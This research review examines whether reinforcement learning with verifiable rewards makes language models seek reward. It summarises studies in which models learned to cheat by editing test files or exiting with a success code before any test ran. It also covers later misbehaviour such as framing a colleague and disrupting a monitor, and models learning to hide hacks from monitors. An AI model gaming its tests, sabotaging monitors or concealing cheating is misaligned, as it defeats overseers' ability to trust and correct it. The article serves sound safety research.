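To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Its training may have been incomplete, since the original model already favoured the grader.

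Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied a more independent check with two models that it had trained by RLVR on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 86 |
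| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had affected more than one habit. The ranking also fits Redwood's impression that the training had a stronger effect on GPT-OSS-120B.

This is a before-and-after test of RLVR on finished models, which makes it more relevant to ordinary products than the o3 result. But the training tasks had a loophole, and the models learned to use it. Repeating the training on the same tasks with the loophole closed would show whether RLVR has this effect when a model can't cheat.

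The fine-tuning on documents may also have changed more than beliefs. Afterwards, the GPT-OSS-120B hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the unmodified model. It still hacked in another way, passing an impossible test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the unmodified model.

### One production run and a failed replication

The o3 result comes from a single training run. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it. Other models have shown signs of being aware of a grader, though a model can be aware of its grader without serving it. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activations at Anthropic, which detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model wrote nothing about it.

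*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, tried to repeat the experiment on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found no effect. It comes closer than the o3 study to isolating RLVR because Olmo's training stages are public.

The two results could both be right. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at the start, enough diversity makes that reasoning dominate by the end. If o3's training was longer and more varied than Olmo's, it would have favoured reward-seeking more.

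The replication may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. One way to tell would be to train an Olmo model to please its grader and see whether the same documents reveal its reward-seeking.

### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

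In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in their coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that such studies suggest reward hacking could lead to deception and even sabotage of research.

Anthropic's models and training environments are private. In March 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute published an open reproduction, which Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The team trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems with three loopholes. One let the program exit with a success code before any test had run. The models learned about the loopholes either from a system prompt that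 included an instruction not to use them, or from about 70,000 invented documents.

With the system prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did and both GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models trained on documents misbehaved in three of the tests afterwards, with two runs of each model:

| Model and run | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
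|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The misbehaviour was serious but mostly limited to framing a colleague and, in some runs, disrupting a monitor. The report's average scores understate it somewhat. They equal the sum of the test results divided by six, but the team had dropped two of the original six tests. Dividing by the remaining four raises the first 7B run's average from 12.8% to 19.3%.

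Golechha and colleagues also repeated the training with the loopholes closed, which helps separate the effect of hacking from the effect of RLVR itself. The 32B models that learned to hack were significantly more misaligned than this control. The evidence for the 7B model was less clear, partly because its control also became slightly more misaligned. Hacking therefore seems to account for much of the effect, and RLVR without loopholes did little harm in these runs.

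The documents may account for some of it. They raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also suspect that their three loopholes were too easy to memorise. A model that has to find new ways of cheating might develop a more general tendency to cheat.

### Ways to limit the spread

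Inoculation prompting is meant to stop hacking from leading to other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model then hacks without disobeying anyone, which should give it less reason to become disobedient in general. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's study as part of the evidence that this helps, but describe the method as a partial remedy. It did not clearly work in the open reproduction. Olmo 7B learned to hack under all six prompts the team tried, and its highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague came with inoculation prompts.

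Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment when they trained with a KL penalty, but the model's traces then often described an honest attempt at a problem before the model cheated in its code. The drop may partly reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. The team had too few runs to be confident of either effect.

Developers can also try to stop the model from learning to hack. Penalising every hack that a monitor catches may teach the model to hide its hacks, as seems to have happened in Google's run with the misapplied penalty. Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which still trains the model on hacks that the monitor flags, but changes only a designated set of added parameters when it does. Developers delete these parameters at the end of training. Deleting them prevented even some hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.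 So far, the researchers have tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

### Training on beneficial traits

If bad habits learned in one area can spread to others, perhaps good ones can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote synthetic conversations that each call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible risks. In one, a director wants a firmware update on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their status lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

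The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. They trained one only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with these conversations. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests built independently of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

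In one version, the added conversations were only about health. That model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception, so overlap in subject matter can't explain the improvement.

The improvements also held when the researchers used prompts to push the model towards harmful behaviour. They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, but the results of that test are harder to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

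The 9.1 points are the difference between two trained models, not the change from their common starting point, so they show that a small amount of well-chosen data helps, but not whether the standard training made the model worse. The criteria for good responses require judgement, so this part of the training is not RLVR, though a developer could add it to an RLVR run.

A reward-seeker that has learned that graders like honesty would also score better on alignment tests. The transfer from health to code is consistent with either a real change in character or a general belief about what graders reward. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to both of OpenAI's models would help separate these explanations. If the model trained on beneficial traits stayed honest after learning that its grader rewards dishonesty, its better scores would be stronger evidence of a real change in character.

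In an open replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, using open RLVR tasks as the ordinary data. The model improved on the traits in new domains and on alignment tests, and it resisted harmful prompts better, as in OpenAI's study. The effects were much weaker in two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and that the newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible. Better data could solve the first problem, but if the main reason is that the newer models had less room to improve, the method would be most useful for models that start out poorly aligned.

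### Separating the pressures within a run

A before-and-after comparison shows how much a trait changed but not which part of the training changed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report verifying the framework on several training pipelines and models.

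A simple calculation illustrates the general idea, though Apollo's framework may divide the pressures differently. In the argument from Cho and colleagues, a trait becomes more common if it goes together with success. For a small update, the change is roughly proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If the reward is the sum of a checker's score and a judge's score, the covariance splits as well:

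Cov(trait, total reward) = Cov(trait, checker's score) + Cov(trait, judge's score)

Suppose a model cuts corners in half of its attempts. The checker passes 60% of those attempts and 40% of the others, while the judge gives them average scores of 0.3 and 0.7. Then

checker: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.05

judge: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.10

The total is −0.05, so cutting corners becomes less common, even though the checker encouraged it. Without the judge, it would have become more common. Someone who compared the model before and after training might wrongly conclude that the checkable tasks were harmless.

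This calculation, like Cho and colleagues' argument, would miss a habit that spreads from the training problems to harmful requests, so researchers would still have to test refusals directly. But it could help explain why Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's safety score rose 18 points, by showing whether the checkable tasks contributed to the rise or reduced safety by less than the judged chat improved it.
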